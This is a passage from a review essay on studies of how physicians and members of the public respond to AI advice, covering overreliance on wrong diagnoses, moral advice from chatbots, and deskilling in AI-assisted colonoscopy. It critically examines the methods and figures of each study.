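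In the first experiment, the researchers expected physicians with a better opinion of AI to follow the labels more closely, but neither general attitudes to AI nor trust in this system made a detectable difference. Asking doctors whether they trust AI might therefore do little to help a hospital identify those at risk.

### Better answers, with some right ones lost

In these experiments the researchers made up the errors, but Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used mistakes made by a working system. Their program, CORA, answers dermatology questions with a language model and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and citations, judged whether each passage supported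 that answer, and kept or changed their own. The invitation did not mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% (67.0 to 74.5) to 82.6% (80.0 to 85.2). Thirty-seven physicians improved and one got worse. Across 736 decisions, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

When physicians were wrong and CORA was right, they adopted its answer 64.3% of the time (56.9 to 71.4). When they were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time (51.0 to 78.4). Underreliance and overreliance, counted over disagreements, were therefore both about 35%. Physicians did not follow CORA blindly, since they accepted right advice nearly twice as often as wrong advice. The rate of overreliance also depends heavily on which cases are counted, since the 17 right answers that physicians abandoned when CORA was wrong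 make up 35% of the relevant disagreements but 2% of all decisions.

The physicians' judgement of the citations made a large difference.

| | Gave way when CORA was right | Gave way when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judged at least one citation supportive | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Judged no citation supportive | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Physicians who thought a passage supported CORA's answer were almost as likely to defer to a wrong answer as to a right one. Chanda and colleagues suggest that physicians have trouble telling a passage that establishes the answer from one that is only about the right disease or drug.

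The 65% comes from only 23 decisions, and the researchers did not randomly vary the citations. The physicians judged the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so deference to the answer may have led them to judge its citations more favourably. No comparison group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so a second look may account for part of the 11.8-point gain. Experiments designed to test explanations and warnings can better settle such questions.

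### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive care unit

Doctors were much better at rejecting wrong advice in a more realistic setting. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 intensive care doctors in a mock ward in London with working monitors, a mannequin as the patient and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, chose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, and could change the doses after seeing a recommendation.

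The researchers wrote all six recommendations, of which four were safe and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses. After each one, they asked the doctor whether she would stop the recommendation if it were about to take effect automatically. The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (75 to 91) and 29% of the safe ones (21 to 37). The paper's headline figure of 92% for unsafe advice (86 to 98) also counts doctors who asked for a senior or second opinion. In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse then made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two doctors, both junior, gave in and let an unsafe dose go ahead.

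The setting favoured vigilance in several ways. The researchers told the doctors that the system had done well on past data but had not been tested prospectively. They also chose extreme doses, which they acknowledge could inflate the stopping rate. A doctor who has just been asked "would you stop this?" is likely to look for a reason to stop it. Doctors on a real unit would also be under more pressure.

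The 29% is a poor measure of underreliance because nobody knows the best dose for an individual patient with sepsis. The doctors' own first choices varied widely, so a doctor who stopped a "safe" recommendation may have had a good reason.

Festor and colleagues also measured how far the advice moved each doctor, with a formula common in research on advice:

influence = (final dose − initial dose) / (recommended dose − initial dose)

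If a doctor plans 100 ml of fluid an hour, the software recommends 300, and she settles on 150, the influence is 50/200, or 0.25. A value of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. The influence of unsafe advice did not differ significantly from that of safe advice. This suggests that a doctor can refuse a dangerous dose and still move her own towards it, though a study of 38 doctors doesn't prove that the two influences were equal.

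The researchers tracked the eye movements of half the doctors. These doctors looked at the AI screen 37% more when the advice was unsafe, but they did not look more at the patient's chart or monitor. They apparently noticed that something was wrong without rechecking the patient's data to find out what.

### Advice that helps, and advice that doctors don't use

Clinicians also need to be willing to change their minds to benefit from good advice. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 US physicians a video of a patient with symptoms that suggested a heart problem. The script was the same for everyone, but half of the physicians, chosen at random, saw a White man play the patient and half saw a Black woman. The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions about risk and treatment,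 and could revise each answer after reading GPT-4's response or asking it questions themselves.

Scores rose from 47% to 65% for the White man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman. The improvement of about 18 points in each group is very unlikely to be due to chance. Scores improved most on the first question, where the right answer was full-dose aspirin and referral to an emergency department. Only 12% of physicians had initially given that answer, and most had preferred an urgent stress test within two or three days.

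The trial is good evidence that doctors will accept a correction, but weaker evidence about bias. GPT-4 improved scores by almost the same amount in both groups, but with one case and 25 physicians in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest difference. The patients shown to the two groups also differed in both race and gender, so opposite effects might have cancelled out. Physicians who saw the Black woman scored about 16 points higher than the other group before the advice and still scored about 15 points higher after it. The initial difference was the reverse of what an earlier study found with the same videos.

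The researchers did not deliberately give physicians wrong advice, so they could not measure overreliance. They reported that when they repeated their prompts in May 2024, a newer version of ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test, which they had marked as the wrong answer. Physicians this open to persuasion might have followed that advice too.

Other trials suggest that physicians sometimes underuse a tool. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 experiment with 50 physicians. Those who could use a language model had a median diagnostic score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with conventional resources. The physicians who could use the model may have rejected good advice, or they may have asked it poor questions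 and never received good advice.

*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of error. The study used 315 cases with images, drawn from medical examinations and similar sources. For each case, three physicians ranked three answers by how willing they were to adopt them. One answer came from o3, an OpenAI model, with tools such as a literature search and clinical calculators, and the physicians could see it using them. Another came from o3 without the tools, and the third came from the older GPT-4o.

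Yan and colleagues counted a wrong answer ranked first as overreliance and a right answer ranked lower as "aversion". Overreliance was 23.9% with the tools and 27.4% without them. Aversion was 4.6% with the tools and 52.9% without them, which looks like a large reduction in underreliance.

The ranking itself produces some of these errors. A physician had to put one answer first even when all three were wrong, and was then counted as overreliant. When two answers were right, only one could come first, and ranking the other lower counted as aversion. Even with the tools, o3 was right on only 34.9% of cases, so the physicians must often have chosen among bad answers. The three physicians preferred answers with visible research behind them, but the results are weak evidence of how they or other doctors would act on a single recommendation for a patient.

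*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in actual consultations in which an automated classifier could hardly tell the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. The researchers call this compelling evidence that physicians didn't directly adopt the chatbot's content. The evidence would be stronger if they knew how often the chatbot disagreed with the physicians, since notes will look alike whenever a physician would have reached the same conclusion alone.

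### Experience, time pressure and the order of advice

Experience seems to help doctors resist wrong advice in some tasks. When the suggestion was wrong in Dratsch's experiment, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, though they still misjudged more than half of those mammograms. In intensive care, junior doctors stopped 79% of unsafe recommendations and senior doctors 83%, a difference that could be due to chance. The juniors made up for the difference by asking for another opinion more often, in 70% of cases compared with 28%.

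Medical training did not visibly protect physicians against wrong advice when they treated an invented disease. This fits the other results if experience helps mainly by giving doctors their own answer to compare with the tool's. A radiologist who has read thousands of mammograms has such an answer, but these physicians had no experience of the invented disease to draw on.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied experience and time pressure together. They asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 microscope images. The experts did this first alone and again, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimates. In each round they had limited time for half of the images.

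The AI's estimates improved performance overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert who had been right without the AI was wrong after seeing its inaccurate estimate. Rosbach and colleagues cite rates of 6% to 11% from earlier research in other specialties. These rates can be compared with the 35% for CORA only if the researchers counted the same kinds of cases.

Time pressure did not make such reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. The experts gave the AI's estimate more weight when they were short of time. Those who had more experience, or who had been more confident when working alone, relied on it less. Those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, perhaps because agreeing with it reassured them.

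Overall, the AI's estimate affected the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own earlier estimate. The researchers call this anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to information one has already seen. But averaging two independent estimates often reduces error, and the researchers note that giving advice about half the weight is generally rational. If the experts made a mistake, it was giving too much weight to inaccurate estimates, which is hard to avoid without knowing which ones are inaccurate.

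Whether doctors answer before or after seeing the advice might affect how they respond to it. A doctor who has already given an answer may defend it, whereas one who sees the advice first may never form her own view. In the studies of CORA, intensive care doses and chest pain, doctors answered first, while the physicians given meaningless labels saw the label first. These studies differed in too many other ways for a comparison to show the effect of order. Correct advice early on might also build trust, which is why the first ten suggestions in Dratsch's study were correct. Yet *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging in the diagnosis* describes a study in which the order of correct and incorrect suggestions made no difference to whether physicians accepted later ones.

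The sharpest conflict is between the radiologists, who usually went along with wrong suggestions, and the intensive care doctors, who usually stopped them. The most likely explanation is that the errors in intensive care were easier to see. A massive dose of a vasopressor for a patient with high blood pressure looks like a mistake, but a slightly wrong category on a mammogram could be a difference of opinion. The intensive care doctors also knew that the system was unproven.

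### From unchecked facts to moral choices

In all these experiments, the advice is wrong by some factual or clinical standard. Doctors often fail to check it well enough to catch the error, including doctors who have every opportunity to do so. These results do not show that doctors adopt a tool's values.

If an infection that has since cleared had pushed Mrs Pruitt's risk score up to 45%, the experiments give some reason to fear that her oncologist would miss this, or would let the score influence her even if she doubted it. It is a separate question whether the oncologist would also come to share the hospital's view that 45% is the point at which to talk about dying.

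However, a doctor can act on a value judgement she does not hold. A doctor who took the cost-based risk score studied by Obermeyer and colleagues at face value would have favoured healthier White patients over sicker Black patients, although she had never decided that spending mattered more than illness. That assumption was built into a score that looked factual. A tool's values can therefore affect patients through factual advice that the doctor does not check, even if her own values do not change.

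It is hard to predict whether doctors would defer more or less to openly moral advice. They might defer more because errors are harder to notice. An alert threshold of 5% looks as normal as one of 15%, and no biopsy or recovery will later show that it was wrong for this patient. But they might defer less if they have a view of their own, which is probably why the experienced radiologists did better. An oncologist who has known Mrs Pruitt for a year has a view about whether to wait for the wedding. She can also base her trust in a tool's diagnoses on its record, but she has no such record for its moral advice, although she might trust that too out of habit.

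*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* is the trial that comes closest to these questions. In it, 92 US physicians answered open-ended questions about how to manage five patients. The researchers chose management because such decisions have "no clear right answers". Physicians who could use GPT-4 scored higher than those with only conventional resources. But the researchers scored the answers against lists of good responses that experts had agreed on over several rounds, so the higher scores show only that physicians with GPT-4 came closer to the experts' consensus.

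## Experiments in which advice bears on a moral choice

To find out whether a tool affects ethical reasoning, researchers have to measure decisions as well as beliefs, because an oncologist may learn that a patient has less time to live than she thought and still do what she had planned. Few experiments with clinicians have measured both, and most experiments on explicitly moral advice have recruited members of the public.

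### A better forecast and the same decisions

Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, gave 51 US oncologists three written cases of advanced lung cancer. For each patient, the oncologists estimated life expectancy in months and said whether they would refer the patient to palliative care now. They also said whether they would discuss advance care planning, which covers the treatment a patient would want if she became too ill to say. They then reread the case with an added sentence giving a hypothetical algorithm's forecast, and answered the same questions.

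The forecast gave a range of months, a comparison with the oncologist's other patients, or both. An estimate counted as accurate if it fell within a third of the figure from a published prognostic index, which the researchers had updated with advice from lung cancer specialists. The number of accurate estimates rose from 84 to 116 out of 153, a gain of 20.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 13.9 to 27.9). Nearly all of the gain came from forecasts that included a range of months. The comparison alone added only 2.0 points, which suggests that a second look at the case did little by itself to improve accuracy.

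The recommendations hardly changed. Based on the published percentages, about two of 153 answers on care planning changed, and about one of 153 on palliative care.

An obvious explanation is a ceiling effect, in which nearly everyone has already chosen the recommended option before seeing the forecast, so few people are left to switch to it. The rates before the forecast show where this could apply.

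| Patient's prognosis | Life expectancy on the index | Would refer to palliative care | Would discuss care planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 4.5 months | 94.1% | 98.0% |
| Intermediate | 21 months | 72.5% | 82.4% |
| Good | 35 months | 43.1% | 64.7% |

The patient with an intermediate prognosis offers the best test of whether a forecast changes recommendations for palliative care, because 14 oncologists had not referred her and a forecast of 18 to 24 months could plausibly have changed their minds. Only three oncologists had not recommended palliative care for the patient with a poor prognosis, so there was almost no room for improvement. For the patient with a good prognosis, 29 had not recommended it, but a forecast of 30 to 40 months gave them little reason to start. If anything, that forecast might have led some of the other 22 to delay the referral, and hardly any did.

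A better forecast can also leave a decision unchanged for good reasons. Suppose an oncologist refers patients whom she expects to live less than two years. If the forecast lowers her estimate from 30 months to 21, she should refer the patient. If it raises her estimate from 14 months to 21, her decision should stay the same, even though her estimate is much more accurate. She cannot learn from the forecast whether two years is the right cut-off, because that is a value judgement. The guidelines recommend both steps for all three patients, so an oncologist who follows them has no cut-off.

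The oncologists evidently did not all follow the guidelines, since their referral rates fell steeply as the prognosis improved. Some of them should therefore have crossed their own cut-offs when they changed their estimates. Parikh and colleagues suggest that the oncologists may have anchored on the decisions they had made a moment earlier. The yes-or-no questions would also have missed a doctor who still said no but now planned to raise the subject a month sooner. The oncologists may also have behaved better than usual because they were being studied, as their initial rates were higher than those reported in practice.

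The physicians whom Goh and colleagues tested on chest pain changed their decisions much more readily. GPT-4 advised them on the decision itself, whereas the oncologists received only a forecast and had to work out what followed from it. The oncology experiment suggests that the figure of 45% alone would probably not change the plans of Mrs Pruitt's oncologist, but it did not test a message that recommends a conversation. Hospitals have tried such messages in routine care.

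### The weight of an algorithm's forecast

Clinicians' beliefs may also depend on where a forecast comes from. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, Bruun, White and colleagues (2022) asked 283 palliative care professionals, nearly all in the UK, to estimate the chance that each of five patients with advanced cancer would survive two weeks. The participants then saw a second estimate and gave a final answer. Half believed the second estimate came from a prognostic algorithm and half believed it came from another clinician, but the algorithm had produced it in both cases.

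The researchers calculated what fraction of the distance towards the advice each person moved, much as Festor and colleagues did for drug doses. The average was 0.44 for the algorithm and 0.31 for the clinician. After allowing for repeated answers from the same person, the difference was 0.12 (0.07 to 0.18). Someone who began at 60% and was advised 80% would end up at about 69% if she thought the advice came from the algorithm and 66% if she thought it came from a colleague.

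This is weaker evidence of undue deference than it may seem. The researchers told the algorithm group that the tool had been as accurate as a doctor or a nurse in an earlier study, but they report no such reassurance about the colleague. The colleague also always came from a different profession, so doctors thought the advice came from a nurse. It is reasonable to prefer a validated tool to one unknown person's opinion. Both groups also stayed closer to their own first estimates than to the advice.

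Estimates like these inform decisions about resuscitation, hospice transfers and when to call the family, but Bruun and colleagues did not ask for any decisions.

### Telling the public what is right

Researchers have used the footbridge dilemma to test how openly moral advice affects the public's judgments. In the dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path, killing him. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) had 1,269 people read advice for or against pushing the stranger and then say whether pushing him was right. The advice came with or without an argument and was attributed to either ChatGPT or an unspecified "moral advisor". The table shows the percentage who thought it right to push.

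| Source of the advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without an argument | 78% | 19% |

Opposite advice produced gaps of 43 to 59 percentage points. Participants found the advice more plausible when it came with an argument, but the argument had no detectable effect on whether they followed it. With ChatGPT, the gap was larger without an argument, though chance could explain that.

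Krügel and colleagues conclude that people find moral dilemmas unpleasant and seize on any advice that lets them escape. They also think people justify this to themselves afterwards. Among participants who followed the advice, those who thought it came from ChatGPT gave the source less moral authority than those who thought it came from a moral advisor, but they rated the same advice as more plausible. This result is consistent with the explanation but does not establish it, because the experiment did not measure distress. Participants may instead have treated the advice as a hint about the correct answer.

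The experiment also had no group without advice, so it cannot show how far each piece of advice moved people from the view they would otherwise have held. Most people normally judge that the stranger should not be pushed, so the advice to push probably had the larger effect. The wording of the advice came from an earlier experiment, *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*. ChatGPT had argued sometimes for and sometimes against the sacrifice when asked essentially the same question for that experiment, so people were following advice that could easily have gone the other way.

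### When reasons make a difference

A newer experiment found that the reasons given with advice matter a good deal. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) put 18 dilemmas to 165 people in Russia. One group answered alone. A second answered on a video call with six actors posing as participants, who all gave the same answers. The other two groups heard a synthetic voice that they believed belonged to an AI system. One of these groups heard only the voice's choice, while the other also heard a sentence or two of philosophical justification. On 12 of the dilemmas, the researchers had the actors and the voice give answers chosen to contradict accepted moral norms.

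On the study's index, where a lower score is supposed to mean more conformity, the averages were 1.12 with the actors, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that gave none. The first two did not differ significantly, but both differed clearly from the third. People seemed to conform to the AI that gave reasons about as much as to a unanimous group.

The paper describes the index confusingly. It says that a low score means agreement with "predicted" answers, and that those came from the group who answered alone. Taken literally, this would mean that people with low scores had resisted the advice. Venerina and colleagues evidently intend the opposite, and their conclusion depends on that reading. They also report no test comparing the group given the bare advice with the group that answered alone, so the bare advice may have had a smaller effect or none.

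Participants on the video call also wrote down their answers privately, and 56% of their spoken answers differed from the written ones. With the AI that gave reasons, only 2.6% of answers differed from the private ones. People apparently agreed aloud with the group to avoid standing out, whereas those who agreed with the AI also did so in private.

The two experiments had conflicting results on whether reasons matter, but they used very different advice. Krügel and colleagues used a single dilemma in which serious moral theories support each answer, so neither piece of advice would have looked absurd. The Russian participants heard a series of odd answers. In interviews, some who had heard no reasons concluded that the system was badly trained, and one called it "simply a soulless machine". Reasons could have made the same answers seem carefully thought out. Repetition may have mattered too,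 since hearing several strange answers gives a person more reason to distrust their source than hearing one.

If this is correct, people accept a bare recommendation when it seems reasonable and want reasons when it seems wrong. A doctor might then follow a bare score of 0.3 for continuing Mrs Pruitt's life support, because her case is finely balanced, but ignore the same score for a young patient who is recovering. A language model that produced a fluent argument for stopping the young patient's treatment would be more dangerous than the score alone. Neither experiment varied both the reasons and how surprising the advice was, so this remains a guess.

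### Chatbots with a moral theory

Users can also argue back to a language model. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One argued from deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even if they would do more good than harm. The other argued from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences.

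The researchers measured participants' leanings with 20 dilemmas about harmful acts. In ten of them the harm brings a greater benefit, so the two theories conflict. In the other ten it does not, and both theories reject it. Let *R*(c) be the share of harmful acts a person rejects when the theories conflict, and *R*(a) the share she rejects when they agree. The standard formulas for her utilitarian leaning *U* and deontological leaning *D* are

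*U* = *R*(a) − *R*(c)

*D* = *R*(c) / (1 − *U*)

Someone who rejects nine of the ten acts when the theories agree and five of the ten when they conflict has a *U* of 0.4 and a *D* of about 0.83. If she later rejects only three when they conflict, *U* rises to 0.6 and *D* falls to 0.75. The method distinguishes a person who cares about consequences from one who doesn't mind harm, because the second would accept harmful acts even without a great benefit.

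In the first study, 124 people answered the dilemmas alone, answered them again a week later after discussing each one with a chatbot, and answered alone again two weeks after that. Each chatbot strengthened the leaning it argued for and left the other leaning unchanged. Right after the discussions, the groups that used the two chatbots differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological leaning and 0.98 in utilitarian leaning. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73.

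Lyu and colleagues take this as a sign that people had internalised the chatbots' principles. But the participants answered the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier conclusions. The second study, with 274 Americans, offers a partial check because participants also answered questions about 11 policies that the chatbots had not discussed, including assisted dying, compulsory vaccination and quarantine. The deontological chatbot strengthened people's deontological leaning, and people with a stronger leaning were less willing to vote for each of the 11 policies. This evidence is indirect because the researchers did not assign people's leanings at random, so other differences between people could explain part of the link.

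The utilitarian chatbot made people more utilitarian but didn't affect their views of the policies as much. Lyu and colleagues had predicted this, because two people who both care about consequences may expect very different consequences from the same policy. Among the oncologists, forecasts improved but decisions stayed the same. Decisions depend on both facts and values, so changing only one may not change the decision.

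Two smaller studies also found that people change their moral judgements after hearing from a chatbot. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that 53 people changed their ratings of moral scenarios after talking to a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and that the effect was larger two weeks later. Their ratings did not change after conversations with a control chatbot. The persuasion did not carry over to punishment, so here too people changed a judgement without changing every related decision. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), more than 30% of participants completely reversed a moral judgement after reading a model's counterargument. No group read a counterargument from a person, which might have been just as persuasive.

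### The experiment that is missing

The natural next step would be to give clinicians the same case but vary which values the advice favours, then compare their choices and reasons. A search of PubMed, arXiv and the web found no such experiment, although one may exist among studies of nurses, students or triage.

Most of the materials for such an experiment already exist. Researchers could take Chandak and colleagues' 50 dilemmas and randomly give physicians advice that favours autonomy, advice that favours beneficence, or no advice. The group without advice would show how much each kind of advice changed physicians' choices, which the footbridge experiment could not. To learn whether physicians had weighed the advice, researchers could ask them to think aloud. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) did this with clinicians who were using a real AI system's recommendations for treating sepsis.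 Some ignored the recommendations throughout, some accepted or rejected each one in full, some picked out the parts they agreed with, and some accepted at least part of every recommendation. A count of final decisions could easily miss the difference between the last two groups.

Software for one such moral choice is already available to test. Thoral, de Metz and colleagues asked 36 intensive care doctors in Amsterdam whether they would continue life support, continue it for a one-week trial or withdraw it in 25 invented cases (*Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, 2026). They used the answers to build a program that estimates what share of colleagues would make each choice for a new patient. In their example, the program estimated that 9% would choose to continue.

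The program colours each factor according to how strongly it counts for or against continuing. This shows some of the values behind its output, which come from the doctors' own choices. In the model, the odds of continuing rather than withdrawing fall by a factor of about 27 if the patient would probably find the expected disabilities unacceptable. They fall by a factor of more than 250 if the patient is 85 rather than 40, assuming each 15-year step counts equally, which the researchers' own checks call into question. A doctor who thinks age should matter much less could use the display to see why she disagrees with her colleagues, but she could also give in when she sees the 9%.

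Thoral and colleagues acknowledge that the program may reinforce majority opinion. They argue that showing percentages instead of a recommendation reduces this risk, but they did not test how the program affects decisions. The Russian experiment gives some reason to doubt their argument, since people facing a unanimous group changed what they said aloud even when they privately disagreed. But a percentage on a screen exerts less social pressure than six people on a video call, and it lets a doctor in the minority see that others share her view.

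### Whether clinicians would respond like the public

Clinicians have several advantages over people who answer trolley problems, who have no practice at the choice they are given. An intensive care doctor regularly decides about life support, within laws and professional rules she knows. She has met the patient and may soon have to explain her decision to the family. In the trial by Bruun and colleagues, doctors gave outside estimates less weight than physiotherapists, healthcare assistants and other staff did (0.34 compared with 0.50). The oncologists' decisions were very stable, and Festor and colleagues found that most intensive care doctors stopped dangerous doses.

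But medical experience is not the same as training in ethics, and Benzinger and colleagues note that too little ethics education may be one reason doctors and nurses feel unfit to handle moral decisions. If people follow moral advice to escape an unpleasant choice, clinicians have a stronger motive to do so than the public, because their dilemmas are real. Years of professional experience made no clear difference to how much weight Bruun's participants gave advice. The lay experiments also exposed people to a chatbot for one session at most, whereas a doctor might consult the same model every day for years.

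Initial distrust of AI may not protect clinicians for long either. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, people preferred the AI's advice in 27% of dilemmas at first and in 47% once they had evidence of its quality. When the researchers hid the source, people preferred the AI's advice in 53.7% of dilemmas.

Clinicians will probably resist moral advice better than the public when they know the patient and already have a view, as Mrs Pruitt's oncologist does. A doctor covering the clinic for a week has only the record and the message, and may resist the advice little better than someone reading about the footbridge dilemma for the first time.

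## Evidence from tools in routine use

Most of the experiments had people use a tool for a single session, but a hospital may run the same software for years. Records from routine use cover real patients and longer periods. They show what clinicians did with a tool and sometimes what they did without it, but they rarely include the clinicians' reasons.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) asked whether doctors who get used to this help find fewer adenomas without it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only this study when it searched for direct evidence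 of deskilling from medical AI.

Four Polish centres introduced the AI in late 2021 for a trial in which the system was on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done on "off" days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction, while doctors were learning to use the AI. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

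The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The rate for advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on the AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off. However, they did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and other things changed at the same time. In January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, or the extra patients may have had fewer adenomas to find.

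The procedures done with AI give some support to this explanation. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on days when the AI was on. This is also below the original 28.4%, though chance could explain the difference. If doctors had only become worse at working without AI, the rate with AI should have stayed at 28.4% or above, because the tool is designed to raise detection. Deskilling could still explain both falls if doctors had also become less watchful when the AI was on.

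The fall was also uneven. The rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. It fell further at centres where it had been higher at the start, which Budzyń and colleagues accept could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by ones closer to the average.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. She also says it is unclear whether the trial had randomised all the later patients to colonoscopy without AI. The overall detection rate was low by American standards, so the result may not apply to doctors who normally find more.

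Even if the fall is real, the doctors may have improved at other tasks. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that when a tool takes over a task, doctors practise it less and give more attention to other tasks. They call this "skill reallocation" and think it becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. The study did not measure whether the Polish doctors got better at anything else. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe the study as hypothesis-generating.

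### Contrary results

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. This measure doesn't require a laboratory to confirm the type of polyp, so the rates in the two studies are not directly comparable, but the changes within each row are informative.

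| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues: 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After allowing for differences between doctors, the researchers found no significant lasting gain or loss in either group. The inexperienced doctors' rate appeared to stay higher afterwards mostly because some of the doctors with low rates did very few procedures in the last phase.

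This result doesn't refute the Polish one. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval extends to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, and more than a year passed between the first and last phases, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some deskilling.

The Polish doctors were also still using AI on some days and working without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once the tool is gone. If so, it would resemble a lapse of attention more than a lost ability. That would be reassuring for a hospital that stops using AI, but less so for one where the AI fails for an afternoon.

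A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), analysed 4,712 patients at a hospital with AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. Adenoma detection without AI did not decline between 2021 and 2023, and doctors who started with high detection rates seemed to improve. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons.

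Much larger datasets exist, but they mostly don't measure deskilling. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US veterans' health system, in which AI raised adenoma detection. That is good evidence that the tool helps while it is on. Yuichi Mori, a co-author of both the Polish and Norwegian studies, says in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) that more research is needed to confirm deskilling.

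The Polish result makes the moral deskilling argument somewhat more plausible, because it suggests that even very experienced doctors can change within months. It does not show whether their moral judgement would change in the same way.

### Alerts that prompt goals-of-care conversations

Some hospitals already use messages like the one beside Mrs Pruitt's name. *Using Electronic Health Record Mortality Data to Promote Goals-of-Care Discussions* (Mahendraker, Gutierrez-Asis and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of one with hospitalists, doctors who care for patients only during a hospital stay. The patients had been transferred to an Indiana hospital from elsewhere, so their doctors barely knew them. If a model put a patient's risk of dying within 30 days above its threshold, the researchers messaged the doctor on the patient's second day. They asked whether the doctor agreed that the patient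 was at risk, how high the risk was, how she had judged it, and whether she planned a goals-of-care conversation or a palliative care consultation.

The doctors agreed that all 42 patients were at risk, but planned a conversation or consultation for only nine. In the month before the alerts began, they were planned for four of 42 similar patients. The paper reports this difference as highly significant (*p* < 0.001), but a standard chi-square test on the same numbers gives a *p* of about 0.13, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Within 72 hours, seven patients in the alert group had had the conversation, compared with two in the comparison group.

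The pilot was not randomised, and the groups differed in several ways, including where the patients had come from. Asking doctors about their plans may also have prompted some of those plans. At best, the pilot suggests that a message can lead to a few more conversations.

A randomised trial with oncologists by Manz and colleagues, published in *JAMA Oncology* in 2023, provides better evidence that prompts change what doctors do. Software identified outpatients with cancer who had a high risk of dying within 180 days, and prompted their clinicians to have conversations about serious illness. According to Mahendraker and colleagues, the prompts increased the number of conversations. Together with the experiment in which 51 oncologists improved their forecasts but kept their plans, this suggests that a prompt to act changes what doctors do more than a prognosis alone. But the settings were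 very different, and neither study directly compared a prompt with a prognosis.

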